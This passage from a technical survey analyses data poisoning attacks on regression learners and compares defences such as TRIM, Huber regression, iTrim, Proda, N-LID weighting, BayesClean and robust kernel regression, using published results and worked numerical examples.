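Jagielski and colleagues used three data sets: warfarin doses, interest rates on loans, and house prices. After they turned categories into yes-or-no columns, the data sets had 167, 89 and 275 inputs, respectively. They took 1,400 records from each and used a third, about 470 true samples, for training. The contamination fraction ranged from 4% to 20%.

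Even 8% poison changed the predicted warfarin dose by about 75% for half of the patients. The attacks did less damage on the loan data, which a linear model fitted poorly even without poison. This agrees with the break-even calculation, in which a larger σ means a smaller k when the adversary has to keep its responses within a fixed range.

Jagielski and colleagues compared the undefended models with models defended by TRIM, Huber regression, RANSAC or RONI. RANSAC fits a model to a random sample of the points, counts how many other points fit badly, and tries again if too many do. RONI, short for "reject on negative impact", trains with and without each point and rejects points that make predictions worse on a validation set. The next table gives the results for ridge regression on the house data.

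| Method | Mean squared error, relative to the unpoisoned model |
|---|---|
| No defence | 60 |
| Huber regression | 198 |
| RONI | 71 |
| RANSAC | 4.7 |
| TRIM | within 1% of 1 |

RONI fails here because a single point among hundreds has little effect, and its validation set can also contain poisoned points. TRIM's error stayed within 1% of the unpoisoned model's for both ridge regression and LASSO (which penalises the absolute sizes of the coefficients), except for LASSO on the house data, where TRIM's error was 6% lower.

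However, Jagielski and colleagues gave TRIM the exact number of poisoned points, which someone training a real model would not know. They gave RANSAC the same number and also chose its sample size to give the lowest error.

*Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks* (Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues, 2020) reports a more serious problem in the 2018 code. The code placed the poisoned points after the true samples in the data table, and TRIM's first round fitted the first n rows. These were exactly the true samples, so TRIM began from the fit it was supposed to find. The published algorithm calls for a random subset of n points instead, which almost always contains poison.

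Weerasinghe and colleagues shuffled the rows and repeated the comparison on five data sets, using two versions of the 2018 attack and up to 20% poison. TRIM still had a lower average error than undefended ridge regression in eight of the ten comparisons, and a higher one in the other two, both on simulated radio transmissions. The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. In one test on house prices, the paper reports that poison raised ridge regression's error by 15% and that TRIM cut the error by 70%. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the paper also reports that all the methods did about equally well without poison.

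*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) is the broadest of these early studies. It covers 26 data sets and seven regression methods, four linear (including Huber regression) and three nonlinear. The adversary knew neither the model nor the training data, and had only a smaller data set from the same source. It added poisoned points numbering up to 10% of the true samples. At 4%, the mean squared error of most methods doubled.

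In the warfarin test, 2% of the data was poisoned. The data set came from 59 contributors, so this is about as much as an average contributor supplied. The next table gives the mean absolute error of the predicted doses for some of the methods, and the median over all seven.

| Method | Clean data | 2% poison | 2% poison, after trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 8.49 | 10.99 | 8.51 |
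| LASSO | 8.49 | 11.20 | 8.49 |
| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | 8.41 |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 9.86 |
| Support vector regression | 10.85 | 12.52 | 11.19 |
| Median of all seven | 8.49 | 11.07 | 8.51 |

Müller and colleagues counted a dose as acceptable if it was within 20% of the correct dose. The poisoned training points cut the number of patients with an acceptable dose by about 21% in the median case, and trimming reduced this loss to zero.

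This was far beyond the point where trimming starts to beat least squares. With about 3,300 training patients and 177 inputs, discarding 10% beats least squares once the poison shifts the predictions by about 0.2σ. If the noise is normal, raising the mean absolute error from 8.49 to 11.07 takes a shift of about 0.8σ.

### Why did Huber regression fail in one study and succeed in the other?

Huber regression tripled the damage on the house data in Jagielski and colleagues' 2018 study, but poison barely affected it in Müller and colleagues' 2020 warfarin test. Leverage is a plausible explanation, because Huber regression limits the effect of large residuals but not of extreme inputs. The poisoned points in the 2018 study lay at the edges of the input range. Those in the 2020 test had ordinary inputs and badly wrong responses, which Huber regression handles well.

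The tests by Weerasinghe and colleagues allow a rough check, because they used the same kind of attack on data sets with very different numbers of inputs. A point at a corner of the input range is extreme in every input at once, so its leverage grows with their number. Suppose there are d uncorrelated inputs, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, each with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2. The leverage of a corner point, measured against n true samples, is then

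h_c = (1 + 6.25d)/n

The next table compares this rough value with the error of Huber regression relative to undefended ridge regression, for both versions of the attack.

| Data set | Inputs | Training points | h_c of a corner point | Error of Huber regression relative to ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 274 | 840 | 2.0 | +100%, +47% |
| Radio transmissions | 111 | 502 | 1.4 | +29%, +7% |
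| Loans | 88 | 840 | 0.66 | +22%, +24% |
| Computer hardware | 6 | 125 | 0.31 | −36%, −40% |
| Electrical grid | 12 | 840 | 0.09 | −7%, −2% |

Huber regression did worse than ridge regression on the three data sets where a corner point has the most leverage, and better on the other two. Real inputs are correlated and often take only the values 0 and 1, so the exact values of h_c mean little, but the large differences between them probably hold.

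Müller and colleagues found support for the same conclusion when they tested a neural network against one of the 2018 attacks, which puts its points at the edges of the range. With 10% poison, the network's mean squared error rose only from 0.051 to 0.055. Few true samples lie near the edges, so a flexible model can fit the poisoned points there without changing its predictions elsewhere. A linear model can fit them only by tilting, which changes its predictions across the whole range.

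Leverage explains why Huber regression fails to help, but not why it does worse than ridge regression, which faces the same high-leverage points. Part of the reason may be that Huber's loss also limits the pull of true samples that fit badly, which are the points that counteract the poison. Another part may be that ridge regression penalizes large coefficients, which keeps it from moving far in directions where the inputs hardly vary. Jagielski and colleagues mention tuning only the threshold of Huber regression, not a penalty. But a missing penalty cannot fully explain the difference, because Huber regression did about as well as ridge regression without poison in the tests by Weerasinghe and colleagues.

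The two studies also used different amounts of poison, up to 20% in one and 2% in the warfarin test of the other, but this is unlikely to be the main reason their results differ. Averaged over the 26 data sets, Huber regression also held up well as the poison increased to 10%, while the error of most other methods rose steadily. Leverage therefore looks like the main difference, although none of these experiments varied leverage alone.

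### Guessing how much to discard

In practice, the learner has to guess how many points are poisoned. Müller and colleagues tested the effect of wrong guesses by poisoning the warfarin, loan and house data at 4% and running TRIM with guesses from 0% to 10%. The average test error was lowest at the correct guess and rose on both sides. A guess that is too low leaves poisoned points in the fit, while one that is too high removes clean samples, so the remaining ones no longer represent the data the model will be used on.

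The harm from a high guess is often hard to see in prediction errors, because most of the error is noise that no model can predict. With 13 coefficients and 840 points, uncertainty in a least-squares fit adds only about 1.5% to the noise variance, and discarding 10% of the points raises this to 2.8%. With 275 coefficients, the figures are 33% and 58%. This may be why the defences did so little harm on the clean data of Weerasinghe and colleagues, who suggest that the data sets contained many redundant points. A high guess does more harm when the model has many coefficients or when the discarded points belong to a rare group.

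Liu and colleagues note that their method needs only a lower bound on the number of true samples. If there are more true samples than the learner assumes, it can treat the surplus as poison that the adversary could have added. The error guarantee still holds, but only at the level for the larger, assumed amount of poison. Overestimating the amount of poison is therefore safer than underestimating it, as long as the learner can do without the true samples it loses.

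A learner would normally choose a setting like this by cross-validation, which fits the model to part of the data with each candidate value and measures the error on the rest. This fails here because the held-out data contains poisoned points too. Suppose the held-out set has the same composition as the training set in the twelve-point example, with ten true samples and two poisoned points at (2, −6). The mean squared error on it is 6.9 for the poisoned line, y = −1, and 10.9 for the true line, y = x, so cross-validation would choose the poisoned line. A small validation set known to be clean would solve the problem, but Müller and colleagues assume that the learner doesn't have one.

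Minimising the loss on the kept points is no better a guide to how many points to discard, because that loss falls whenever the learner discards more. Discarding the worst-fitting 20% of a clean normal sample lowers the mean squared residual by 56%.

### iTrim

The training loss is still useful if the learner looks at how fast it falls. Müller and colleagues built their method, iTrim, on this idea:

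1. Choose a maximum share of poison and a series of guesses from zero up to it.
2. Run TRIM with each guess and record the loss on the points it keeps.
3. Take the first guess whose loss differs from that of the previous guess by less than a threshold t.
4. Return the points that TRIM keeps with that guess.

On the warfarin data with 4% poison, the loss fell by several orders of magnitude as the guessed share of poison rose from 0% to 4%, and hardly changed after that. Above 4%, the learner has already removed the badly fitting poison and starts to discard true samples.

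The twelve-point example shows the same pattern. The next table gives the exact trimmed fit's sum of squared residuals over the kept points for each of two placements of the two poisoned points.

| Points discarded | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison at (2, −6) | 82.5 | 51.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Poison at (2, 1) | 3.75 | 2.81 | 1.92 | 1.25 |

With the poison at (2, −6), the loss stops falling steeply once two points are discarded. iTrim stops at the first guess that no longer lowers the loss by much, so it discards three points, including one true sample. Losing that sample hardly changes the line.

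The same rule makes iTrim discard some points from clean data. In their main comparison, Müller and colleagues used six guesses of the poisoning rate between 0% and 14%, so the smallest guess above zero is 2.8%. On clean normal data, discarding that much raises the variance by about a fifth. This increase is small compared with the effect of always discarding for 14%, as TRIM did there. iTrim had lower error than TRIM almost everywhere, and its advantage was largest when the poisoning rate was much lower than the 14% TRIM assumed.

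The threshold t matters little when the kink is sharp. With all inputs and responses scaled between 0 and 1, values of t from 0.0001 to 0.05 gave similar results, and Müller and colleagues settled on 0.001. But the loss may have no kink. With the poison at (2, 1), the loss falls by a similar amount at each step, so it doesn't indicate that two points are poisoned. All the results for iTrim come from an attack whose responses were badly wrong, which is the easiest case for this method.

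### Proda

*With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes Proda, which addresses another weakness of TRIM, its dependence on a single random start. Proda draws many small random subsets of γ points and fits a model to each. It then refits each model to the n points it fits best and keeps the refitted model with the lowest error. This is close to FAST-LTS with one concentration step per start.

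Wen and colleagues choose the number of subsets so that at least one is almost certain to be clean. A subset of γ points is clean with a probability of about (1 − ε)^γ. To keep the chance of having no clean subset below one in 100,000, the learner needs

ln(0.00001)/ln(1 − (1 − ε)^γ)

subsets. At ε = 20%, this is 38 subsets of 6 points, about 5,900 subsets of 28 points, or about 807,000 subsets of 50 points. Because γ has to exceed the number of inputs, the method is practical only for small models. Wen and colleagues used between three and eight inputs from each data set in their tests of the defence. With all 275 inputs of the house data, Proda would need more than 10²⁷ subsets.

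The argument for Proda is that TRIM could, in the worst case, go through an exponential number of subsets before it stops. In the Proda paper's own comparison, however, TRIM took 0.021 seconds on average, while Proda took more than 800 seconds with subsets of 50 points at 20% poison.

The learner still has to know how much poison there is, because Proda needs n. Wen and colleagues recommend assuming 20%, as an upper limit on what an adversary can realistically control. The next table gives the mean squared errors they report for LASSO when the learner assumes 10% or 20%.

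| Data set | Clean data | Assumed share | True share 4% | True share 12% | True share 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.030 | 10% | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.075 |
| House prices | 0.030 | 20% | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| Warfarin | 0.036 | 10% | 0.001 | 0.037 | 0.104 |
| Warfarin | 0.036 | 20% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

When the learner guesses that 10% of the points are the adversary's and the true share is 20%, the error is two to three times that on clean data, though still below that of an undefended model. The table cannot establish that a high guess is harmless, though it appears to, because Wen and colleagues measured the error on the points that Proda kept. Discarding the points that fit worst lowers that error even if they are true samples. Measuring the harm from a high guess requires a separate clean test set, like the one Müller and colleagues used.

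### Weighting by N-LID

Weerasinghe and colleagues avoid the choice of a discarded share by giving every point a weight. Their weights depend on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), an estimate of how many dimensions the data occupy around a point. Let r₁ to r_m be the distances from a point to its m nearest neighbours, with r_m the largest. The estimate is

LID = −1 / (average of ln(rᵢ/r_m))

The N-LID of a point is the average LID of its neighbours divided by its own LID. Poisoned points tend to have a higher N-LID than true samples because they lie slightly apart from the data around them. The learner scales the N-LID values to the range 0 to 1, gives a point with scaled value v the weight 1 − √(2v − v²), and fits a ridge regression with these weights.

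This lowers weights quickly. A point with v = 0.1 keeps 56% of its weight, and a point with v = 0.5 keeps 13%. As a result, many true samples also lose much of their influence. Weerasinghe and colleagues tried gentler weights too, but these gave higher errors. Another version did better on some data sets, but it requires the distribution of N-LID among poisoned points, which in practice means simulating the attack.

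The next table compares the weighting with TRIM on shuffled data. It shows the change in average error relative to undefended ridge regression for both versions of the attack.

| Data set | TRIM | N-LID weighting |
|---|---|---|
| House prices | −38%, −70% | −67%, −68% |
| Loans | −2%, −1% | −12%, −9% |
| Radio transmissions | +32%, +7% | 0%, −4% |
| Computer hardware | −86%, −62% | −76%, −77% |
| Electrical grid | −7%, −1% | −3%, 0% |

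N-LID weighting never did noticeably worse than no defence, and unlike TRIM, it doesn't require knowing how much of the training data is poisoned. It helped least on the grid data, which have only 12 inputs. Weerasinghe and colleagues found that the LID values of poisoned and true samples overlapped heavily there, because LID has a narrow range when there are few inputs.

The attacks in the N-LID paper changed both the inputs and the responses of the poisoned points. N-LID is defined by distances between inputs, so it should be much less effective against poison with ordinary inputs and wrong responses. The warfarin test used this kind of poison, and trimming and Huber regression both worked well there.

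## When is trimming worse than least squares?

Trimming can do worse than least squares when poisoned points pull the fitted line so close to themselves that true samples have the larger residuals. It did well in tests where the poisoned points had large residuals.

### Two poisoned points at (10, 7)

Take the ten true samples from earlier sections, at y = x ± 0.5, and add two points at (10, 7). The true line predicts 10 there, so each poisoned point has a residual of −3 against the clean fit, six times as large as that of a true sample. However, its leverage measured against the true samples is 1/10 + 100/20 = 5.1, so the two points together close 91% of the gap. The normal equations for all twelve points are

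12a + 20b = 14
20a + 220b = 160

and the least-squares line is y = −0.054 + 0.732x.

The poisoned points have residuals of only −0.27 from this line, and seven of the ten true samples fit worse. The two worst are (2, 2.5), with a residual of 1.09, and (−2, −2.5), with a residual of −0.98. A trimmed learner with h = 10 discards these two, although they pull the slope hardest towards its true value. It refits to y = −0.019 + 0.709x, which passes within 0.07 of the poisoned points. The same two true samples still fit worst, so the learner stops. Trimming has moved the slope estimate from 0.732 to 0.709, further from the true value of 1.

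This line is the exact solution of least trimmed squares (LTS), so a better search would not help. The squared residuals of the kept points sum to 1.87, and no other set of ten points has a lower sum. For the ten true samples and the true line, the sum is 2.5.

In the next table, the two poisoned points have lower responses but stay at x = 10. The alternating algorithm starts from the least-squares fit.

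| Response at x = 10 | Slope, least squares | Slope, alternating algorithm | Slope, exact LTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 1 |
| −6 | −0.43 | −0.50 | 1 |

With poisoned points at x = 10, the exact trimmed solution switches to the true line once their response falls below about 5.6. This limits its slope error to about 0.42, while the error of least squares has no limit. The alternating algorithm does slightly worse than least squares in all four rows. A better search would fix this in the last two rows, but in the first two the wrong line has a lower trimmed objective than the true line.

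### Testing TRIM's guarantee

Theorem 2 of Jagielski and colleagues bounds the error of the exact trimmed fit on some subset of the true samples. Here α = p/n is 20% and the clean fit has a mean squared error of 0.25, so the bound is 0.25/0.8 = 0.3125. The error on the eight true samples that the learner keeps is 0.232, which is within the bound.

The error over all ten true samples is 0.419, 1.68 times that of the clean fit, and the two discarded samples account for more than half of it. The informal reading, that the total error rises by at most about a quarter, is therefore wrong here, as it was with the poison at (2, 1). The next table compares this case with two earlier ones, all with two poisoned points and h = 10.

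| Poisoned points at | Error of least squares | Error of the exact trimmed fit |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −6) | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| (2, 1) | 0.297 | 0.430 |
| (10, 7) | 0.396 | 0.419 |

With the poison at (2, 1), the error of least squares stays below 0.3125 without any defence, while the error of the trimmed fit exceeds 0.3125. A learner might still choose to trim because, in the table, trimming increases the error by at most 0.13 in the two cases where it does harm and reduces it by 3.0 in the case where it helps.

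TRIM can keep poisoned points that are far from the true line, because it can only measure a point's distance from its own fitted line. The points at (10, 7) are 0.07 from the fitted line and 3 from the true one. Jagielski and colleagues had expected that any poisoned points TRIM kept would be close to the true points and contribute little to the damage.

### The 2026 tests

The 2026 study of stealthy poisoning mentioned in the previous section looked for the same effect in real data. The researchers tested TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER, which removes points according to their gradients, on four data sets: loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and household appliance energy use. The poisoned points could lie far from the true data in some tests and lay close to it in others.

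The poisoned points replaced true samples, so the learner also lost good data. The researchers tested seven contamination fractions between 0% and 45% and averaged each result over ten random splits of the data. They measured each defence by its gain,

gain = (error without the defence − error with it) / error without the defence

where the error is the mean squared error on clean test data. A perfect defence would have a gain of 100%, and a negative gain means that the learner would have done better with no defence. There is no lower limit. In the twelve-point examples, exact trimming has a gain of 92% with the poison at (2, −6), −45% at (2, 1) and −6% at (10, 7).

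Poisoned points close to the true data did less damage to an undefended model than distant ones, but still caused significant errors. Against the closest points, most defences did worse than no defence.

Even when the poisoned points could lie far from the true data, some defences helped only at contamination fractions below roughly 15% and did harm above that. TRIM did much better in the 2018 tests, but it was given the exact number of poisoned points and started from the true samples.

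Huber regression did poorly on three of the data sets, whether the poison was near or far, and did better only on the appliance data. That data set is by far the largest, but its size alone is unlikely to explain the better result, because contamination bias does not shrink as the sample grows.

The researchers also drew an artificial example with one input, where the true relation was y = 0.8x and the noise had a standard deviation of 1.2. When they limited how large the poisoned values could be, TRIM rejected several true samples and none of the poisoned points. Its line was notably further from the clean fit than the undefended line was. This is the same failure as with the points at (10, 7).

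### The effect of discarding 40%

TRIM and SEVER need the number of points to reject to be set in advance. Because the poison went up to 45%, the researchers set the defences to reject 40% of the points in every test, even those with little or no poison, which put the defences at a disadvantage.

The efficiency formula for LTS gives a rough estimate of how much this increases the variance of the fit. With 60% of the points kept and normal noise, the efficiency is 0.13, so the variance is 7.8 times that of least squares. The effect on predictions depends on the number of coefficients per training point. The next table gives the gain expected on clean data from the higher variance alone.

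| Data set | Training points | Inputs | Expected gain without poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 253 | 13 | −35% |
| Loans | 3,361 | 88 | −17% |
| Heart disease | 1,599 | 28 | −12% |
| Appliance energy | 9,868 | 16 | −1% |

These values assume exact fits. The researchers trained their linear models with only 30 to 70 gradient steps, which tends to reduce variance, so the real losses were probably smaller. Still, a negative gain at a low contamination fraction on the Boston data could come largely from discarding true samples.

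Discarding 40% of the data also changes the bias. Suppose a learner estimates the mean of a very large normal sample in which 7.5% of the values are poisoned, all at the same distance above the true mean. The next table gives the error of the ordinary average and of exact trimmed fits that discard either the correct 7.5% or 40% of the values.

| Distance of the poison | Average | Discarding 7.5% | Discarding 40% |
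|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8σ | 0.06σ | 0.09σ | 0.33σ |
| 1.5σ | 0.11σ | 0.17σ | 0 |
| 3σ | 0.23σ | 0.01σ | 0 |

If the poison is at 0.8σ, discarding 40% makes the error more than five times that of the plain average, because all the poisoned values fall inside the narrow window that the learner keeps. At 1.5σ, the window excludes all the poison, and discarding 40% works much better than discarding the correct share.

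Discarding such a large share of the points may therefore have exaggerated the losses in the 2026 tests, but it probably did not cause them, because a learner that discards exactly the right number still does worse than the average in the first two rows, by about half. When the amount of poison is roughly known in advance, the tests are better evidence that trimming can do harm than of how much harm it does.

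### When poisoned points fit better than true samples

Another experiment compared defences on artificial data, where TRIM was given the exact number of poisoned points. Above a contamination fraction of about 24%, TRIM no longer identified all of them. The proposed explanation is that enough poisoned points move the fit so far that the true samples have the larger residuals, so TRIM removes true samples instead of poisoned ones.

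In the thesis *Indiscriminate data poisoning against supervised learning*, Carnerero Cano (2024) defines poisonability as the number of poisoned points at which the two groups have the same mean error on the poisoned model, and determines this number for linear regression.

The number depends strongly on leverage, as the ten-point data set shows. If the adversary adds k copies of a point with residual r and leverage h_c against the clean fit, each copy's residual from the new line is r/(1 + kh_c). The next table compares the mean squared residuals of the two groups.

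| Poisoned points | Contamination fraction | Poisoned points' error | True samples' error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at (2, −6) | 33% | 10.2 | 7.9 |
| Six at (2, −6) | 38% | 8.2 | 9.1 |
| One at (10, 7) | 9% | 0.24 | 0.37 |

The adversary needs six copies at x = 2, but only one point at x = 10, to make the poisoned points fit better on average than the true samples. So no fixed contamination fraction is safe for a method that ranks points by their residuals from a poisoned fit, and the 24% threshold applies only to one artificial data set.

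Like TRIM, SEVER and Proda, which fits many small random subsets, in most cases did well on the real data at low contamination fractions and worse at high ones. Proda was at a disadvantage, however, because the researchers used subsets of only five points to save time. The data sets have between 13 and 88 inputs, and five points cannot determine that many coefficients.

### BayesClean

The 2026 study proposes a defence called BayesClean, which does not need a guess at the number of poisoned points. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which treats the coefficients as uncertain and gives every prediction a standard deviation as well as a mean. The learner proceeds in four steps:

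1. Fit a Bayesian linear regression to all the points, and estimate the noise variance from the same data.
2. For each point, compute the predicted mean μ and the predictive standard deviation s.
3. Keep the point if its response is within c₁s of μ, reject it if it is more than c₂s away, and flag it for inspection if it is in between.
4. Fit the final model to the kept points.

The predictive variance has two parts:

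s² = noise variance + xᵀΣx

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the uncertain coefficients, so the second part is largest for inputs far from the bulk of the data.

BayesClean estimates the noise variance from the residuals, and poisoned points that disagree with the true samples make the residuals larger. The interval around each prediction therefore widens as more of these points are added. If the noise variance were fixed, s could only shrink as more points arrived. The number of rejected points depends on the data. In the artificial comparison, BayesClean still filtered out the poisoned points at a contamination fraction of 30%.

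In all the tests on real data, the researchers used c₁ = 0.5 and c₂ = 1.5 and also rejected the flagged points, so the learner kept only points within half a standard deviation of the prediction. On clean, normally distributed data, that is 38% of the points, fewer than any other defence kept.

This reduces precision less than one might expect. The interval is centred on the first fit and the learner refits only once, so the final fit stays close to the first. When the learner estimates a mean, about 92% of any small error in the first fit remains after the refit. The final fit's variance on clean data is 1.2 times that of least squares, compared with 7.8 times for a trimmed learner that discards 40% of the points.

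The same property limits how much BayesClean can repair. If the poison doubles the estimated standard deviation and the learner then rejects all the poisoned points, the refit still retains about 71% of a small error in the poisoned fit. This is because the learner kept only the true samples close to that fit.

In the published tests, BayesClean was competitive with the other defences when there was little poison and the poisoned points could lie far from the true data. Above a contamination fraction of roughly 20% to 30%, it did better than most of them, even when the poisoned points lay close to the true data. Its gain was steadier and sometimes rose with the amount of poison. This fits the calculation above, since a method that stays near the undefended fit is unlikely to do much worse than that fit.

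The comparison also included DUTI, a 2018 method that uses a small set of trusted points to find errors in the rest. It did well on three data sets but poorly on the Boston data, where it had only eight trusted points for a model with 13 inputs. A learner with enough trusted points can therefore use DUTI instead of BayesClean.

High leverage is also a problem for BayesClean. With two poisoned points at (10, 7), the first fit is practically the least-squares line, and the estimated noise has a standard deviation of about 0.64. At x = 10, s is 0.77, so the learner keeps any response within 0.39 of the prediction, including the poisoned points, which are 0.27 away. It keeps only four of the ten true samples, and the final line is y = 0.7x. The error on the true samples is 0.43, slightly worse than with trimming or no defence. The term xᵀΣx contributes to the problem because it allows the largest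 deviations at the most extreme inputs.

The tests leave other questions open:

- The researchers scaled all the data using the mean and standard deviation of the clean training points. A real learner would have to estimate these from poisoned data.
- They used the same poisoned points against every defence. An adversary that knew BayesClean's rule could choose points that stay within its intervals.
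- The linear models had no penalty on large coefficients, because cross-validation on clean data had chosen a negligible one. Carnerero Cano found that regularisation can reduce the damage to classifiers if the learner sets its strength using trusted data. A learner with such data might therefore have a better undefended model to begin with.

The printed acceptance rule for BayesClean probably contains a misprint, so it is worth checking before implementing the method. The study describes the rule as an interval around the mean prediction μ, but the printed formula keeps a point if |y| ≤ |μ + c₁s|, which is not such an interval. With μ = −10 and s = 1, it would reject a response of exactly −10.

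No other group appears to have published a test of BayesClean. In the thesis, Carnerero Cano reports good results for an earlier defence based on the same idea, which rejects points by the predictive variance of a Bayesian linear regression. Carnerero Cano also worked on the 2026 study, so this is not an independent test.

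## Can predictions near the training data be trusted?

Whether a prediction near the training data can be trusted depends on which training points the model uses to make it. A straight line uses all of them, so distant poisoned points can change its predictions near the true samples. In the ten-point example, where no true sample lies beyond x = 2, two poisoned points at (10, −6) lower the least-squares prediction at x = 2 from 2 to −1.14.

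A local model uses only the training points near the query, the input where the learner wants a prediction. Suppose it averages the responses of all points within a distance of 1. At x = 2, it averages the four true samples at x = 1 and x = 2 and predicts 1.5. This is 0.5 too low because there are no samples within that distance above x = 2, but the two poison points are too far away to affect the prediction.

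### Flexible models

A neural network has no fixed neighbourhood, but its fitted curve can bend towards distant points. This is why poisoned points at the extremes of the input range hardly raised its error in the tests by Müller and colleagues. Support vector regression and kernel ridge regression, which are also nonlinear, behaved similarly across the 26 data sets. These errors are averages over test points, few of which lie at the extremes, so they are weak evidence about the predictions there.

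A more flexible model helps only if the poisoned points and the true samples have different inputs, because no function can match two very different responses at the same input. In the warfarin test, the poisoned points had ordinary inputs, and the mean absolute error of kernel ridge regression rose from 8.41 to 10.98, almost exactly as much as that of linear ridge regression.

### Outnumbering the true samples in one place

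Local models have the opposite weakness. Suppose there are 1,000 clean samples, with ten in each of 100 equal cells along one input. The true function is zero everywhere, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The learner predicts the median response in each cell. Poisoned points cannot move that median arbitrarily far if they make up less than half of the points in the cell.

The adversary adds 20 points, so the contamination fraction is just under 2%. If it spreads them over 20 cells, each of those cells has one poisoned point among 11, which hardly matters. If it puts all 20 into one cell with a response of 3, two thirds of that cell's points are poisoned. The median is then 3 and the mean is 2, so the median does worse, since the true samples are near 0. Ranking points by their residuals from the mean doesn't help either, because the poisoned points are 1 away and the true samples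 are about 2 away.

Eleven added points are enough for a majority in one cell. An adversary that can modify existing samples needs only six.

If the true inputs are known to be evenly spread, a learner could flag a cell with 30 points as suspicious. A cell with 21 is less suspicious, because when samples fall into cells at random, some cell holds at least 21 of them in about one in seven data sets.

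The learner can also predict from a wider window, where the adversary's 20 points are a smaller share of the samples. But a wide window also smooths out real changes in the function. The next table shows both effects. Its last column gives the error at a sharp peak if the function can change by 0.5 per cell.

| Window, in cells | True samples | Poisoned share | Error of the median from poison | Error from blurring |
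|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 67% | 3.0 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 30 | 40% | 1.0 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 50 | 29% | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 100 | 17% | 0.25 | 1.25 |

If the window contains more true samples than the adversary could have added in total, the median response in the window lies within the range of the true responses there.

### Kernel regression with Huber loss

Zhao and Wan (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Poisoning Attack*, worked out how well any method can handle this trade-off. They start from kernel regression, which predicts at x with a weighted average of the nearby responses:

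Σ K((x − xᵢ)/w) yᵢ / Σ K((x − xᵢ)/w)

The kernel K gives each sample its weight, which is zero beyond a distance w, called the bandwidth. One response can move this average arbitrarily far. Zhao and Wan therefore predict the value s that minimises

Σ K((x − xᵢ)/w) ρ(yᵢ − s)

where ρ is Huber's loss with threshold T. They also restrict s to a fixed range, because a window may by chance contain a single sample, and the adversary may control it.

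Their adversary modifies the responses of q of the N samples and leaves the inputs alone, so ε = q/N. It knows the true function, the noise and the algorithm. The theory assumes that the true function has a limited slope, that the noise has thin tails, and that samples are about equally dense everywhere. With d inputs and up to constant factors, the errors are then at most

average squared error: T²ε · min(ε/wᵈ, 1) + w² + 1/(Nwᵈ)

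worst-point error: Tε/wᵈ + w + ln N/√(Nwᵈ)

The worst-point error is the largest error at any input. In both lines, the first term comes from the poison, the second from blurring and the third from noise.

The cell example explains the first terms. A window holds about Nwᵈ samples, so an adversary that puts all its q modifications into one window controls a share ε/wᵈ of it. Huber's loss limits the error there to about T times that share. The contribution to the average squared error is the square of this error times wᵈ, the fraction of the input space affected, which gives T²ε²/wᵈ. An adversary with more than enough modifications for one window can take over a region that holds a share ε of all the samples. The error in that region is of order T, which contributes T²ε.

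### The best possible rates

Zhao and Wan also prove lower bounds that apply to every method. Up to constants, the contamination part of the error is at least

average squared error: ε^((d+2)/(d+1))

worst-point error: ε^(1/(d+1))

A rough argument gives the same exponents. Suppose the true function is either flat or has a bump of height a. Because the slope is limited, the bump's width is about a in every direction, and it covers a share aᵈ of the inputs. To hide a small shift a under the noise, the adversary has to modify only a share of about a of the samples in the bump. This is a share ε = aᵈ⁺¹ of all samples, so the adversary can hide a bump of height ε^(1/(d+1)). The average squared error is a² · aᵈ = ε^((d+2)/(d+1)).

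The next table gives these limits at ε = 1%, ignoring constants. It shows the square root of the average squared error so the columns are comparable.

| Inputs | Root of the average squared error | Worst-point error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.66 |

As the number of inputs grows, the average error hardly increases, but the worst prediction soon becomes almost useless. In linear regression with normal data, an adversary can force an error of only about 0.016σ at ε = 1%, because distant samples help correct a local disturbance.

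With the right bandwidth, the Huber version of kernel regression reaches the best rate for error at the worst point, apart from logarithmic factors. It also reaches the best rate for average error while q is small, which with one or two input variables means up to roughly √N modified samples, or about 100 in 10,000. Within that limit, the modified samples do not change how fast the average error falls as N grows.

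For larger q, the average error is no longer the best possible. Protecting the most heavily attacked window requires a large bandwidth, and the learner uses the same bandwidth everywhere, so it also blurs the function where there are no poisoned points. With one input variable, the contamination part of the average squared error is then of order ε^(4/3), while the best possible order is ε^(3/2).

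### Removing the spikes

Zhao and Wan illustrate the failure with 10,000 samples from a sine curve and a window that holds about 1,000 of them. When the adversary modifies 250 samples at each of two places, the Huber version stays close to the curve. When it modifies 1,000 at each place, more than half of the local samples are modified, and the fitted curve has a large spike at both places.

A true function with a limited slope cannot have such spikes, so the second step of their method replaces the fitted curve with the closest function that satisfies the slope limit. It measures closeness by the average absolute difference, because a squared difference would give a tall spike too much influence.

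For example, suppose the first fit is 3 in the poisoned cell and 0 in all others, and the function can change by at most 0.5 from one cell to the next. With absolute differences, the closest allowed function is 0.5 in the poisoned cell and 0 elsewhere. Raising that cell further would also mean raising both of its neighbours, which would increase the total difference. With squared differences, the closest allowed function is 1.2 in the poisoned cell, 0.7 in its neighbours and 0.2 in the next cell on each side.

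The correction works because the neighbouring cells are clean. If the adversary adds 55 points (a contamination fraction of only 5.2%), with 11 in each of five adjacent cells, the corrected function still reaches 2.5 in the middle cell.

Zhao and Wan prove that the corrected method has nearly the best possible average error for any q, and its worst-point bound stays the same. They compared it with other methods on 10,000 simulated samples with one or two inputs, modifying up to half of the responses:

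- Median-of-means with 20 groups did no better than plain kernel regression. A group's estimate can fail as soon as it contains one bad sample.
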